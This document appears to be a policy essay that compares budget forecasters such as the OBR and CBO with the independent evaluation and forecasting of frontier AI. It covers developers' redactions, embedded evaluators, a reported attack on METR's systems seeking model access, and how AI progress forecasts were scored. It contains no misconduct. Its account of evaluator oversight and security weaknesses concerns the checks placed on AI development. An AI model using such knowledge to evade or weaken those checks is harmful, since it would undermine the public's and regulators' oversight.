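Her first benefit, that competitors learn from each other, also conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting, which is to prevent this. The conflict is limited because copying a way of monitoring AI agents makes a rival safer, while copying a training method speeds up its development. Evidence about acceleration is harder to deal with because figures that show how fast a company is moving may also reveal its methods.

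### How good the case for secrecy is

Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information on computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

Budget forecasters rarely have to worry that publishing their work will help competitors. The Office for Budget Responsibility publishes far more of its underlying detail than the Bank of England does, and no rival treasury gains from it. An AI developer, however, loses some of its advantage when competitors learn which training methods work. That is a fair reason to protect a trade secret, but the interest is the company's own and carries little weight against a serious public danger.

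The argument that publication would make other developers faster is stronger, because it is about everyone's safety. If faster AI progress is dangerous, so is helping every laboratory match the leader. But the more AI speeds up a company's research, the more valuable evidence of that speedup becomes to rivals, so this argument justifies the most secrecy when the public most needs to know.

One way to test a redaction is to ask whether a rival could learn from the information how to go faster, or only that someone else has. Anthropic had a good reason to remove the list of bottlenecks in its research, because a rival could use it to decide where to spend money. Its omission in August of the sentence about plausibly exceeding a factor of 2 fails the test, because several companies had already said that AI was speeding up their research.

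If time horizons keep doubling about every three months, training figures from nine months ago describe models about three doublings behind. Publishing figures that old would help rivals less than publishing current ones, and would still let outsiders check old assessments, but it would be too late to help anyone decide about the current model.

METR's own experience supports the worry about attackers. METR (2026) disclosed in *Update on Security at METR* that in March someone stole a key to its account for publicly available models and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. In May, hackers systematically probed its systems, apparently seeking access to leading models. Around the same time, METR accidentally left some sensitive output from AI models reachable through a public tool. It found no sign that the attackers had obtained any of this output, and has since hired a security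 lead.

These incidents, like the OBR's early release, show that a small organisation can struggle to protect valuable information. They are a reason to be careful about giving evaluators secrets, more than a reason to stop evaluators publishing their findings. Embedding helps because evaluators who work on the developer's premises and equipment do not have to take the data home. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), most of them at GovAI, also suggest in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that developers vet the evaluators, supervise them and limit what they carry out of the building. But too much supervision would make it harder for staff to talk candidly with evaluators.

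### Between secrecy and publication

Charnock and colleagues recommend giving developers a narrow right to redact. The evaluator would show the developer a draft, and the developer could remove sensitive information but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would control the text and tell readers whether any redaction affected the conclusions. A developer that refused a request for information would have to give the evaluator a reason. This is weaker than the OBR's legal right to information, but it would leave a record of refusals.

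In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to host a team from the evaluator Apollo Research for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake or grudge, but it could also keep disagreement out of a report. Under such terms, Anthropic could have kept its researcher's remark about hiring out of METR's November assessment by declining to confirm it, and readers would have learned only that something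 was missing.

Even without such terms, an evaluator can publish a list of what the developer withheld. In 2025 Sato, who works at METR, described what METR had removed from its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. None of it had affected METR's conclusions. METR's table for the November assessment serves the same purpose in a more difficult case. Such a list is a small burden on the developer, and it would be more useful if each entry included the reason for the redaction and whether the missing evidence pointed to more risk or less.

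A regulator with full access could also do the checking on the public's behalf. Charnock and colleagues note that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and food production. A law modelled on the OBR's would let an AI regulator demand data and explanations, so a developer could no longer end an investigation by withdrawing access. But outsiders would still have to trust the regulator's findings, and ministers may control its staff and budget. Charnock and colleagues would keep public reports and refer serious concerns to a government body if the developer's board had failed to resolve them.

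Legislators could also demand the evidence themselves. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. A request without legal force is easier to refuse, as the House of Commons committee found when it asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. But even a subpoena would produce evidence only once, and only after legislators had learned that the evidence existed, a difficulty the OBR also had in 2024.

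Wider access may change little if nobody has to act on what evaluators find, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges. Charnock and colleagues therefore want the developer to publish a reply listing the recommendations it will adopt, and to report on its progress. They also want evaluators to publish at least every three months. If a developer named its evaluators and announced the publication dates in advance, a missing report would be as conspicuous as the missing OBR forecast was in September 2022, and no company could withdraw from the arrangement unnoticed.

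## How well independent fiscal institutions have forecast

Protecting a forecaster's money, staff, data and right to publish makes sense only if it then forecasts better than a finance ministry would. It could be less biased or more accurate, and a forecaster can manage one without the other. Suppose one forecaster puts growth half a point too high every year, while another puts it two points too high in half the years and two points too low in the rest. The steady forecaster has a bias of 0.5 and the erratic one has none, but the erratic one's typical miss is four times as large. Statisticians combine the two faults in one measure:

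mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

This comes to 0.25 for the steady forecaster and 4 for the erratic one. Independence should mainly reduce bias, because it prevents ministers from skewing the figures, but it doesn't help forecasters foresee a shock such as a pandemic.

### Comparisons between countries

Debrun and Kinda (2014), in *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility*, compiled the first cross-country dataset of independent fiscal institutions, which the IMF calls "fiscal councils". It covered 29 councils. Countries with well-designed councils had stronger budgets and better economic and budget forecasts. The features that mattered were freedom from political interference in day-to-day work, a role in making or publicly assessing budget forecasts, a strong presence in public debate, and an explicit duty to monitor fiscal rules. But countries with healthy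 budgets may be more willing to create a council.

Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, tried to deal with this problem by following the same countries over time. They took one-year-ahead forecasts from the programmes that 27 EU countries had sent to the European Commission since 1999. In the years when a country had no council, its forecasts of the primary balance (the budget balance before debt interest) were on average more optimistic by about 0.7% of GDP than in the years when one was active. For growth the difference was little more than 0.1 points. They then estimated

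error = country effect + year effect + α·rules + β·council + other factors + ε

where "rules" is an index of the strength of a country's fiscal rules and "council" equals 1 if a council was active the year before. The country effect removes anything permanent about a country, such as a tradition of honest budgeting. The year effect removes shocks that hit every country equally. They ran the equation once on the errors themselves, to measure bias, and once on the size of the errors regardless of sign, to measure accuracy.

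| Forecast | Effect of a council on bias (standard error) | Effect of a council on the size of errors (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, percentage points | −0.34 (0.29) | +0.25 (0.43) |
| Primary balance, % of GDP | −0.74 (0.53) | −1.13 (0.60) |

Only the reduction in the size of budget errors, 1.13% of GDP, is statistically significant, and only at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%. The reduction is large, about two-thirds of the average error. The estimate for budget bias is compatible with anything from an improvement of about 1.8% of GDP to a slight worsening. There is almost no sign that councils improve growth forecasts.

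Beetsma and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. Banks, central banks and international bodies all publish growth forecasts, so an overly optimistic one from a ministry already stands out. But without a council, hardly anyone outside the ministry has the data to forecast the budget in detail.

Stronger fiscal rules were associated with more optimistic budget forecasts, by about 0.3% of GDP for each extra point on the index, probably because a stricter rule gives a minister more reason to appear to meet it. Frankel and Schreger had found that national rules were associated with less optimistic forecasts among euro governments over the deficit limit. The two studies used different indices and countries, so the effect of national rules remains unsettled.

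Beetsma and colleagues also asked whether governments with a council kept to their fiscal rules more closely. The gap between each numerical limit and the actual figure was more favourable by about 1.1% of GDP where a council existed, again significant at the 10% level. The council's effect was no longer significant once they controlled for the budget forecast error, and they concluded that councils improve compliance largely by improving forecasts. That may be right, but the effect could also have lost significance because they had only about 200 observations, which makes it hard to estimate.

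They could not confirm Debrun and Kinda's list of useful features. When they replaced the simple yes-or-no variable with variables for legal independence, a protected budget and similar traits, none stood out. There are now more councils to study, with 54 in the IMF's *Fiscal Council Dataset* at the end of 2024, up from 39 in 2016. However, the dataset records what the law says, not how well the arrangements work. Recent surveys by the OECD and the European Commission also mostly compare how institutions are set up. The strongest mandate is for an independent body to produce the official forecast, but only a handful of countries have this arrangement, too few to learn much about it by comparing countries.

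### The claim about borrowing costs

In evidence to the Treasury Committee, Curtice and colleagues use academic studies published between 2019 and 2025 to estimate that independently monitored fiscal rules cut borrowing costs by 1.2–1.8 percentage points. They apply that estimate to Britain's entire debt to get a saving of £37–55 billion a year.

The debt has more than doubled since 2010, so most of it dates from the OBR's lifetime and older fixed-rate bonds distort that figure less than they might. The larger assumption is that an average across many countries applies to Britain. In late 2025 the government paid roughly 4.5% on ten-year bonds, so the claim implies that it would have paid about 6% without the OBR. That is possible, but Japan has borrowed for decades at some of the world's lowest rates without such an institution. A country's savings, currency and central bank also affect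 what it pays.

Britain had fiscal rules for 13 years before the OBR existed, so the OBR's own contribution must be smaller than the total. Careful governments may also be more likely to adopt rules and to pay lower interest regardless. Long-term interest rates rose by about a point after the 2022 mini-budget, which is similar in size to the estimate, but investors were reacting to unfunded tax cuts as well as to the missing forecast. Independent monitoring probably does lower borrowing costs, but the evidence does not support a figure in pounds for the OBR.

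### The OBR's yearly evaluation

British law requires the OBR to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. It divides each miss into later policy changes, economic surprises, changes in how statisticians classify spending, and the remainder, which is its own forecasting error.

The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) examines the financial year 2024–25. In March 2024 the OBR forecast borrowing of £87 billion, but the government borrowed £152 billion. Tax receipts were almost exactly as forecast, so practically all of the £65 billion error was in spending. About £22 billion came from later decisions to raise departments' day-to-day budgets, partly to cover some pressures that the Treasury had known about but not disclosed. Another £17 billion was debt interest, mainly because inflation was higher than expected.

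The OBR also compares itself with the average outside forecaster. In the table, positive numbers mean that a forecast was too optimistic.

| Forecast made | Growth in 2024, OBR (points) | Growth in 2024, outside average | Borrowing in 2024–25, OBR (% of GDP) | Borrowing in 2024–25, outside average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | −0.3 | −0.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Two years ahead | 0.7 | −0.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
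| Five years ahead | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

Neither is clearly better, and everyone expected too little borrowing. The five-year result for borrowing makes the OBR's forecasts look more accurate than they were. By 2024–25, spending was £216 billion higher than forecast and receipts were £180 billion higher, because inflation raised both, and the two errors nearly cancelled out. The OBR also chose which forecast to evaluate. It used a July 2020 scenario instead of its official March 2020 forecast, which it made before anyone understood the scale of the pandemic. That choice is sensible, and the OBR publishes the March comparison in a supplement, but any forecaster that evaluates its own work has to make such choices.

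Revisions to official statistics can also change the outcome against which a forecast is judged. In March 2024 the OBR forecast that debt would be 98.8% of GDP in 2024–25, and the figure is now 93.2%. In cash terms the debt forecast was only about £12 billion out. Nearly all of the difference between the two percentages came from GDP being larger than forecast, partly because statisticians had revised earlier years upwards.

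The yearly duty has led to corrections. After energy prices jumped in 2022, the OBR assumed that knock-on effects, such as higher wage demands, would add 25% to the direct effect on inflation. It later judged that they had added closer to 50%, and changed its equations for wages and prices. It also answers critics in the same reports. Some had argued that it underestimated how much the government's extra spending in October 2024 would raise growth. The economy grew by 1.4% in 2025, against a forecast of 2%, which is evidence against that criticism, though the OBR accepts that one year's growth can't settle the matter.

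### The OBR's errors since 2010

The OBR's July 2025 evaluation, as quoted by MNI, found that its one-year forecasts had underestimated growth by an average of 0.4 percentage points since 2010. Reuters reported that its five-year forecasts had overestimated growth by 0.7 points. City AM's *OBR hands Rachel Reeves first damning pre-Budget report on UK economy* reported that the OBR had also underestimated borrowing by as much as 3.1% of GDP. Other British forecasters were likewise too pessimistic about the next year and too optimistic about later years.

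According to Parallel Parliament, the government told parliament that the OBR's growth and borrowing forecasts had typically been more accurate than the Treasury's earlier ones. It cited an OBR working paper that assessed 27 forecasts over 13 years. The Treasury's forecasts were from the 20 years before the OBR, when the economy faced different shocks, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to skill and how much to luck. The OBR's record on bias does not look much better, since Frankel found that British forecasts three years ahead had been too optimistic by about 3% of GDP.

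Some of this bias comes from the OBR's duty to base its forecasts on announced policy. For more than a decade, government plans included fuel duty rises that chancellors then cancelled. The OBR had to count the revenue each time, even if it doubted the rises would happen.

### The productivity forecasts

The OBR's most persistent error has been in forecasting productivity, the value workers produce in an hour. Productivity growth largely determines how fast the economy and tax receipts can grow in the long run. This growth averaged 2.2% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and 0.5% in the decade after (Christensen and Thwaites, 2025, *Trend setters*).

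CIPD's *Experts strike back* recounts that in November 2017 the chancellor told MPs that the OBR had assumed at each of the previous 16 budgets and similar statements that productivity growth would return to about 2%. The OBR then cut its productivity growth forecast for the final year by 0.6 points and its forecast of economic growth over five years from 7.5% to 5.7%. It cut the productivity forecast by another 0.1 points in March 2020. In March 2025 it still expected productivity growth to reach 1.25%, which it justified as roughly halfway between the two decades' averages, although productivity growth had averaged 0.1% since the pandemic.

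The cut to 1.0% followed in November 2025. BBC's *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year* (2025) quotes the OBR's explanation that expected rebounds after the pandemic and the energy crisis had "not materialised". On its own, the change would have lowered tax revenue by about £16 billion in 2029–30. But higher forecasts for wages and prices, together with frozen tax thresholds, more than offset this, and before any new measures the OBR expected that year's receipts to be £16 billion higher than it had forecast in March.

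The OBR's downgrade came when recent productivity growth appeared to be good. Official figures showed productivity falling by 0.5% in the year to mid-2025, but they relied on a faulty survey of workers. Using tax records instead, Christensen and Thwaites estimated that productivity had risen by 1.6%. They still supported a downgrade, and thought it was late, because one year's data are erratic and productivity growth had been poor for 17 years.

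### Why an independent forecaster can be wrong in one direction

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) repeatedly over-predicted productivity, which made budgets easier for chancellors, but the evidence that political pressure caused the errors is weak. Outside forecasters with nothing to gain from pleasing the chancellor made similar errors, and the OBR over-predicted under governments of different parties. In November 2025 the OBR reported that ministers, advisers and officials had put no pressure on it to change a conclusion, and it published a log of its contacts with them.

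NIESR's *The Missing Link* attributes the errors to forecasters' habit of expecting productivity growth to return to its historical average without analysing what had changed in the economy. This habit can mislead for many years. Suppose that growth of 2.2% a year for ten years drops permanently to 0.5%, and that a forecaster predicts the average of all the years so far. Five years after the drop, the forecast is (10 × 2.2 + 5 × 0.5)/15 ≈ 1.6%. After ten years it is about 1.35%, and after 15 years about 1.2%, still more than double the true rate. Every forecast after the drop is too high, though the forecaster is honest and updates the forecast every year. The 15-year figure is close to the OBR's assumption in March 2025.

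The alternative is to give recent years more weight, which risks treating a temporary slowdown as permanent. If productivity had recovered in 2013, a forecaster who had cut the trend in 2012 would have pushed the government into unnecessary tax rises. Nobody could tell at the time which mistake was more likely, though it was easier to tell by 2017 and easier still by 2025.

Reluctance to revise made this worse. Christensen and Thwaites calculated that cutting forecast productivity growth by 0.2 points a year would cost the government £14 billion in 2029–30, about as much as adding 2p to the basic rate of income tax would raise. This gives a forecaster a reason to wait for overwhelming evidence before revising, even if no minister complains. The government's margin against its main rule was £22 billion after the November 2025 budget, and the OBR's forecasts for that horizon typically change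 by £21 billion between budgets, so a single revision can easily become a political event. Christensen and Thwaites suggest that the OBR review productivity every year and publish its conclusion before the detailed forecast begins. Small, regular changes would draw less attention than a large one after eight years.

Shared models explain the early errors better than the recent ones. In the early 2010s most forecasters expected a recovery, and a forecaster's reputation suffers little when others make the same mistake. By March 2025 the OBR's forecast was well above those of the Bank of England and most others, so the OBR could no longer attribute its errors to a shared mistake.

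AI forecasters can make the opposite error. When the doubling time of AI time horizons shortens, a forecaster who averages old and new rates will repeatedly predict too little progress. Cotra's successive underestimates are consistent with such averaging but could have other causes.

### The CBO and the CPB

In January 2001 the CBO forecast federal surpluses of $5.6 trillion over the next ten years, more than the nearly $5 trillion the White House forecast. The government instead ran deficits of about $6 trillion. The CBO later attributed roughly 70% of the difference to laws that Congress passed after the forecast, which the CBO is not allowed to anticipate because its projections assume that current law continues. The rest, more than $3 trillion, came from misjudging the economy and tax receipts, as the CBO, though independent, had expected the boom of the 1990s to last.

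The CBO regularly compares its forecasting record with the administration's and with an average of private forecasts, and has found the three about equally accurate on the economy. The comparison with the administration is imperfect because the administration assumes that Congress will adopt the president's plans. The CBO's revenue forecasts have tended to be too high, largely because it did not foresee recessions. In a review it published in 2015, they were too high by about 1% two years ahead and about 5% six years ahead.

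Equal accuracy could mean that the CBO adds little. It could also mean that the CBO keeps White House forecasts accurate, because a White House that expects a rival forecast has a reason to stay close to it. Comparing White House forecasts from before and after the CBO began in 1974 would be a better test, but oil shocks and high inflation in the years on either side would complicate the comparison.

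The CPB's one-year growth forecasts showed no significant bias in Jonung and Larch's comparison. From 1994, Dutch coalitions based their spending plans on a deliberately cautious CPB scenario, and the boom of the late 1990s brought large windfalls. Canada's surpluses also came from deliberate caution, but the CPB published its cautious scenario next to a more favourable one, so the public could see how large the margin was. The CPB also unintentionally overestimated the Dutch deficit by a wide margin in 2023 and 2024, partly because ministries struggled to hire the people they needed to spend their budgets.

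### Whether independence causes the improvement

Countries choose whether to create a fiscal council, and that choice may reflect how honestly they budget. Beetsma and colleagues' country effects control for national habits that stay constant, but not for changes in those habits. A new government that decides to budget more honestly may both create a council and stop biasing its forecasts, and the council's estimated effect would then include improvements that the government would have made without it.

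Governments' motives for creating fiscal councils vary, though. In *Has the OBR experiment been worthwhile?* (2024), Robert Chote, the OBR's first full-time chair, recalls that a former Treasury official advised him not to apply for the job because the new body was probably "a cynical ruse" to let the chancellor dodge responsibility. An article on VoxEU describes an index meant to distinguish genuine councils from smokescreens by their design. If some governments create councils for show, an average over all councils will understate what a genuine one can do.

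The timing of the councils' creation is a more serious problem. Two-thirds of the councils that existed in 2016 began after 2007, including those in some of the countries the crisis hit hardest: Greece in 2010, Ireland in 2011, Portugal in 2012, and Spain and Cyprus in 2014. Suppose a country's budget forecast is too optimistic by 1% of GDP in four ordinary years and by 8% in a crash. If it then creates a council and its error returns to 1%, its average error falls from 2.4% to 1%, even though the council changed nothing. Year effects remove only the part of the crash that all countries shared, so they don't account for Greece suffering far more than Germany.

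The method also leaves out some of the most interesting cases. The Austrian, Belgian, Danish and Dutch institutions were operating before the data begin in 1999, so the "council" variable never changes in those countries and the country effect absorbs it. The estimates therefore don't cover the CPB or the FPB, and mostly describe councils in their first few years.

European law partly answers the objection that only fiscally disciplined countries create councils, because after 2011 it pushed governments to set up independent monitors whether or not they wanted them. Beetsma and colleagues compared councils that arose at home with those created under outside pressure, but there were too few to give a clear answer. They also looked for a factor that affects whether a country has a council but does not directly affect its forecast errors, which would have isolated the council's effect, and found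 none. Controlling for the cabinet's ideology and how often the government changed did not alter the results on forecasts.

The remaining evidence supports independence mainly for budget forecasts. An outside body is likely to make these less optimistic, because otherwise no one is well enough informed to challenge the ministry. Frankel and Schreger, and Beetsma and colleagues, found signs of this using different methods, though neither could prove it. Many others already forecast growth, and there is little evidence that an independent body does so more accurately than the ministry or private economists.

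For AI, this means looking for cases where one party has a monopoly on the information. Outsiders can already compare public models on shared tests, much as many economists forecast growth, so another body doing the same work may add little. A developer's estimate of how much its unreleased models are speeding up its research is more like a ministry's budget forecast, because almost nobody else has the data. The fiscal evidence gives the most reason to expect an independent estimate to help in cases like this, provided the evaluator can see the data and does not share the developer's assumptions about the trend.

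## Checking AI projections against what happened

British law requires the OBR to compare its past forecasts with the outcomes every year. Nobody who publishes AI projections has a similar duty, though several forecasters grade themselves voluntarily. Grading discourages shading, as repeat measurements did in Gujarat, because people are less likely to write down a convenient number if they expect someone to check it. However, many AI projections contain nothing that can be checked.

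### What a projection needs before anyone can score it

A projection needs a date, a probability or range, and a measurable outcome. Ursula von der Leyen's expectation that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026 had a date but no measurable outcome. Dario Amodei's statement that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 gave no probability and was consistent with any outcome.

Developers should not control the measures used to check forecasts about their own work. In late 2024 the website AI Digest collected forecasts of AI progress in 2025 from 421 people. Some questions were about whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels in its own safety policy. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, nobody could grade the question about AI's ability to persuade people, because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

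When there is no agreed way to measure an outcome, forecasters can settle the question by a vote. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. So that forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI) can be graded, LEAP asks whether more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. It is easy to forget that such a forecast predicts the panel's opinion. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented predictions of a future vote as probabilities of the event, and the institute corrected it after readers objected.

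A forecast can also change what people do. If a warning leads a government to slow AI development, the predicted danger may never arrive, and the forecaster will look wrong because the warning worked. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now forecasts when AI will reach each milestone if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that the group had not made this condition clear before. The CBO similarly assumes that current law continues. A forecaster could use almost any delay to excuse a wrong conditional forecast, so they should say in advance what counts as a slowdown and who will decide whether one happened. If they also give a probability for the slowdown, that forecast can be graded too.

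### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The most common proper rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

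Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance. Reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Reporting 10% instead gives 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25, which is worse. A forecaster who believes q and reports p expects a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², so reporting anything other than q makes the expected score worse.

If the score were instead the distance between p and o, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from reporting 30% and 0.30 from reporting 0%, so the rule would encourage people to deny small risks altogether.

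AI Digest's questions about OpenAI's risk levels show the arithmetic on real forecasts.

| Would OpenAI raise its risk level for this category in 2025? | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | 40% | Category dropped | None |

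The average is 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Most of the error comes from the weapons question, and three questions are far too few to judge anyone by. Epoch AI thinks forecasters underestimated how much a model could help people with only basic training.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The site's users collectively scored 0.084, and three AI models scored between 0.16 and 0.18. Scores can be compared fairly only on the same questions, because some questions are harder than others. Squaring the errors removes their direction, so a test for bias also has to average the signed errors (p − o). The three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

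### How long a record takes to build

A short record provides little evidence of whether a forecaster is biased. If a forecaster's yearly errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average error over ten years has a standard error of 2/√10 ≈ 0.63. A true bias of 1 point is then about 1.6 standard errors from zero, but the usual test requires the observed average to be about 2.3 standard errors from zero. The test would detect this bias only about three times in ten. Detecting it eight times in ten would take 34 years of forecasts.

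Answering many questions a year instead of one helps AI forecasters less than it seems to, because one unexpectedly good training method can make all their forecasts too low at once. If the errors on ten questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is about as informative as 1.8 independent questions (10/(1 + 9 × 0.5)).

A simple count of hits is even less informative. Since 2018, the annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This record is unusually open, but a good forecaster making bold predictions and a poor one making safe predictions could both have a 48% hit rate.

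### Why forecasters shade their numbers unpaid

Forecasters can have reasons to misreport even if no interested party pays them. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modelled forecasters whose employers value publicity as well as accuracy. In their model, publicity goes to forecasters who turn out to be right, and it is worth more when few others were right.

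Suppose ten forecasters all believe that growth has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 30% chance of being 3% and a 20% chance of being 1%, and that those who turn out to be right share the publicity equally. If they all predict 2%, each gets a tenth of the publicity half the time, an expected share of 5%. If one of them switches to 3%, that forecaster gets all of it 30% of the time. Forecasters can gain by switching until five predict 2%, three predict 3% and two predict 1%. Everyone then has an expected share of 10%, but half of them are publishing a number they think is less likely to be right than 2%.

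Laster and colleagues tested the idea on 20 years of US economic growth forecasts. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster's predictions, yet many forecasters regularly published numbers far from it. The size of the gap varied by the forecasters' industry, as the model predicted.

Reputation can also pull forecasts towards the consensus. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) found that forecasters who want to seem well informed shade their forecasts towards what everyone already expected if the audience takes those forecasts at face value. They do this because well-informed people are usually close to the truth, and the truth is usually close to expectations. Once the audience allows for this, forecasts are no longer systematically shaded but become vaguer. In a contest where only the winner gets a prize, forecasters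 exaggerate their differences.

For AI, this suggests that commentators who depend on attention will publish more extreme dates than they believe, while official advisers will stay near the consensus or avoid precise claims. A proper scoring rule removes these incentives only if forecasters care about their average score. Announcing a single winner restores the incentive to exaggerate, because a forecaster who is behind can catch up only by gambling on an extreme answer.

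### Surveys, contests and expert panels

Early forecasters greatly underestimated AI's test scores. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. The best model scored about 50%. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the contest's second year, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

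A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had outcomes. Experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they did not underestimate every technology. Individual forecasters also did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly.

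AI Digest's forecasters did better at predicting benchmark results for 2025, with some forecasts too high and others too low. They were mostly young AI professionals, half of whom expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Those who expected this to happen later were about as accurate on the benchmarks.

| Forecast | Median or central forecast | Outcome | Direction of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
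| Best score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Best score on Cybench (hacking), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |

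An outdated starting figure does not easily explain the revenue miss. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the true revenue at the end of 2024 would still have given only $19.2 billion. Cotra, who came third in the survey, also set her 2025 benchmark forecasts too high and her revenue forecast much too low.

LEAP's experts have forecast too low so far. In spring 2026, their median forecast for the longest time horizon at 80% reliability by the end of the year was 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) acknowledges that METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

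The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics. The experts made the forecast in August and September 2025 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026. The forecast's Brier score is a respectable 0.16, but the score does not reflect how early the event came. If the experts had spread their 60% evenly over the period, they would have given the event only about a 5% chance by then. Asking for probabilities at several deadlines would have shown this miss.

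The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024). They gave an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year before had given 2060. Neither date has arrived, so neither forecast has been proven wrong. But an honest forecaster should expect to move a date later about as often as earlier, and a 13-year shift in one year suggests that the previous respondents had underweighted something. In the group's 2016 survey, researchers expected AI to write good high-school essays by about 2026, and it did so several years before then.

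### Extrapolated trends

In METR's original data, time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. Extending the trend by 20 months gives about seven hours for November 2026. By then, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the extrapolation was too low by a factor of nearly six.

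A forecaster who had used the faster doubling time since 2024, about four months, would have predicted 32 hours, which is much closer to the outcome. Both trends were in the data, so the forecast depended on which one the forecaster trusted. Cotra's January 2026 forecast of 24 hours was a compromise, since the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20. She had thought there was only a one-in-five chance of a result above about a working week. METR has since changed its task suite, though, so the outcome is not on quite the same scale as her forecast.

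Extrapolations look too high when compared with AI performance on work inside companies. Naam reports that, at 80% reliability, the task lengths in the AI 2027 scenario were more than 110 times those OpenAI and Google had measured on their own work. The same trend can therefore underestimate progress on tidy tasks and greatly overestimate it on messy ones, so forecasts of AI progress have to specify the kind of task.

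### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later. The AI Futures Project, which they run, has since graded the scenario.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. Scores on SWE-bench Verified reached 74.5% by mid-2025, against a predicted 85%, and AI was speeding up research less than predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The 65% figure is an average across categories. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but nearly half of them concern computing power.

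In August, the group put the pace at 70–90%. Part of this apparent improvement may come from its removal of the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss. The group disclosed the change, and dropping expired predictions is reasonable for measuring the current pace, but a record of accuracy has to include the old misses.

The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. Its timelines lengthened during 2025. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which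 put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance.

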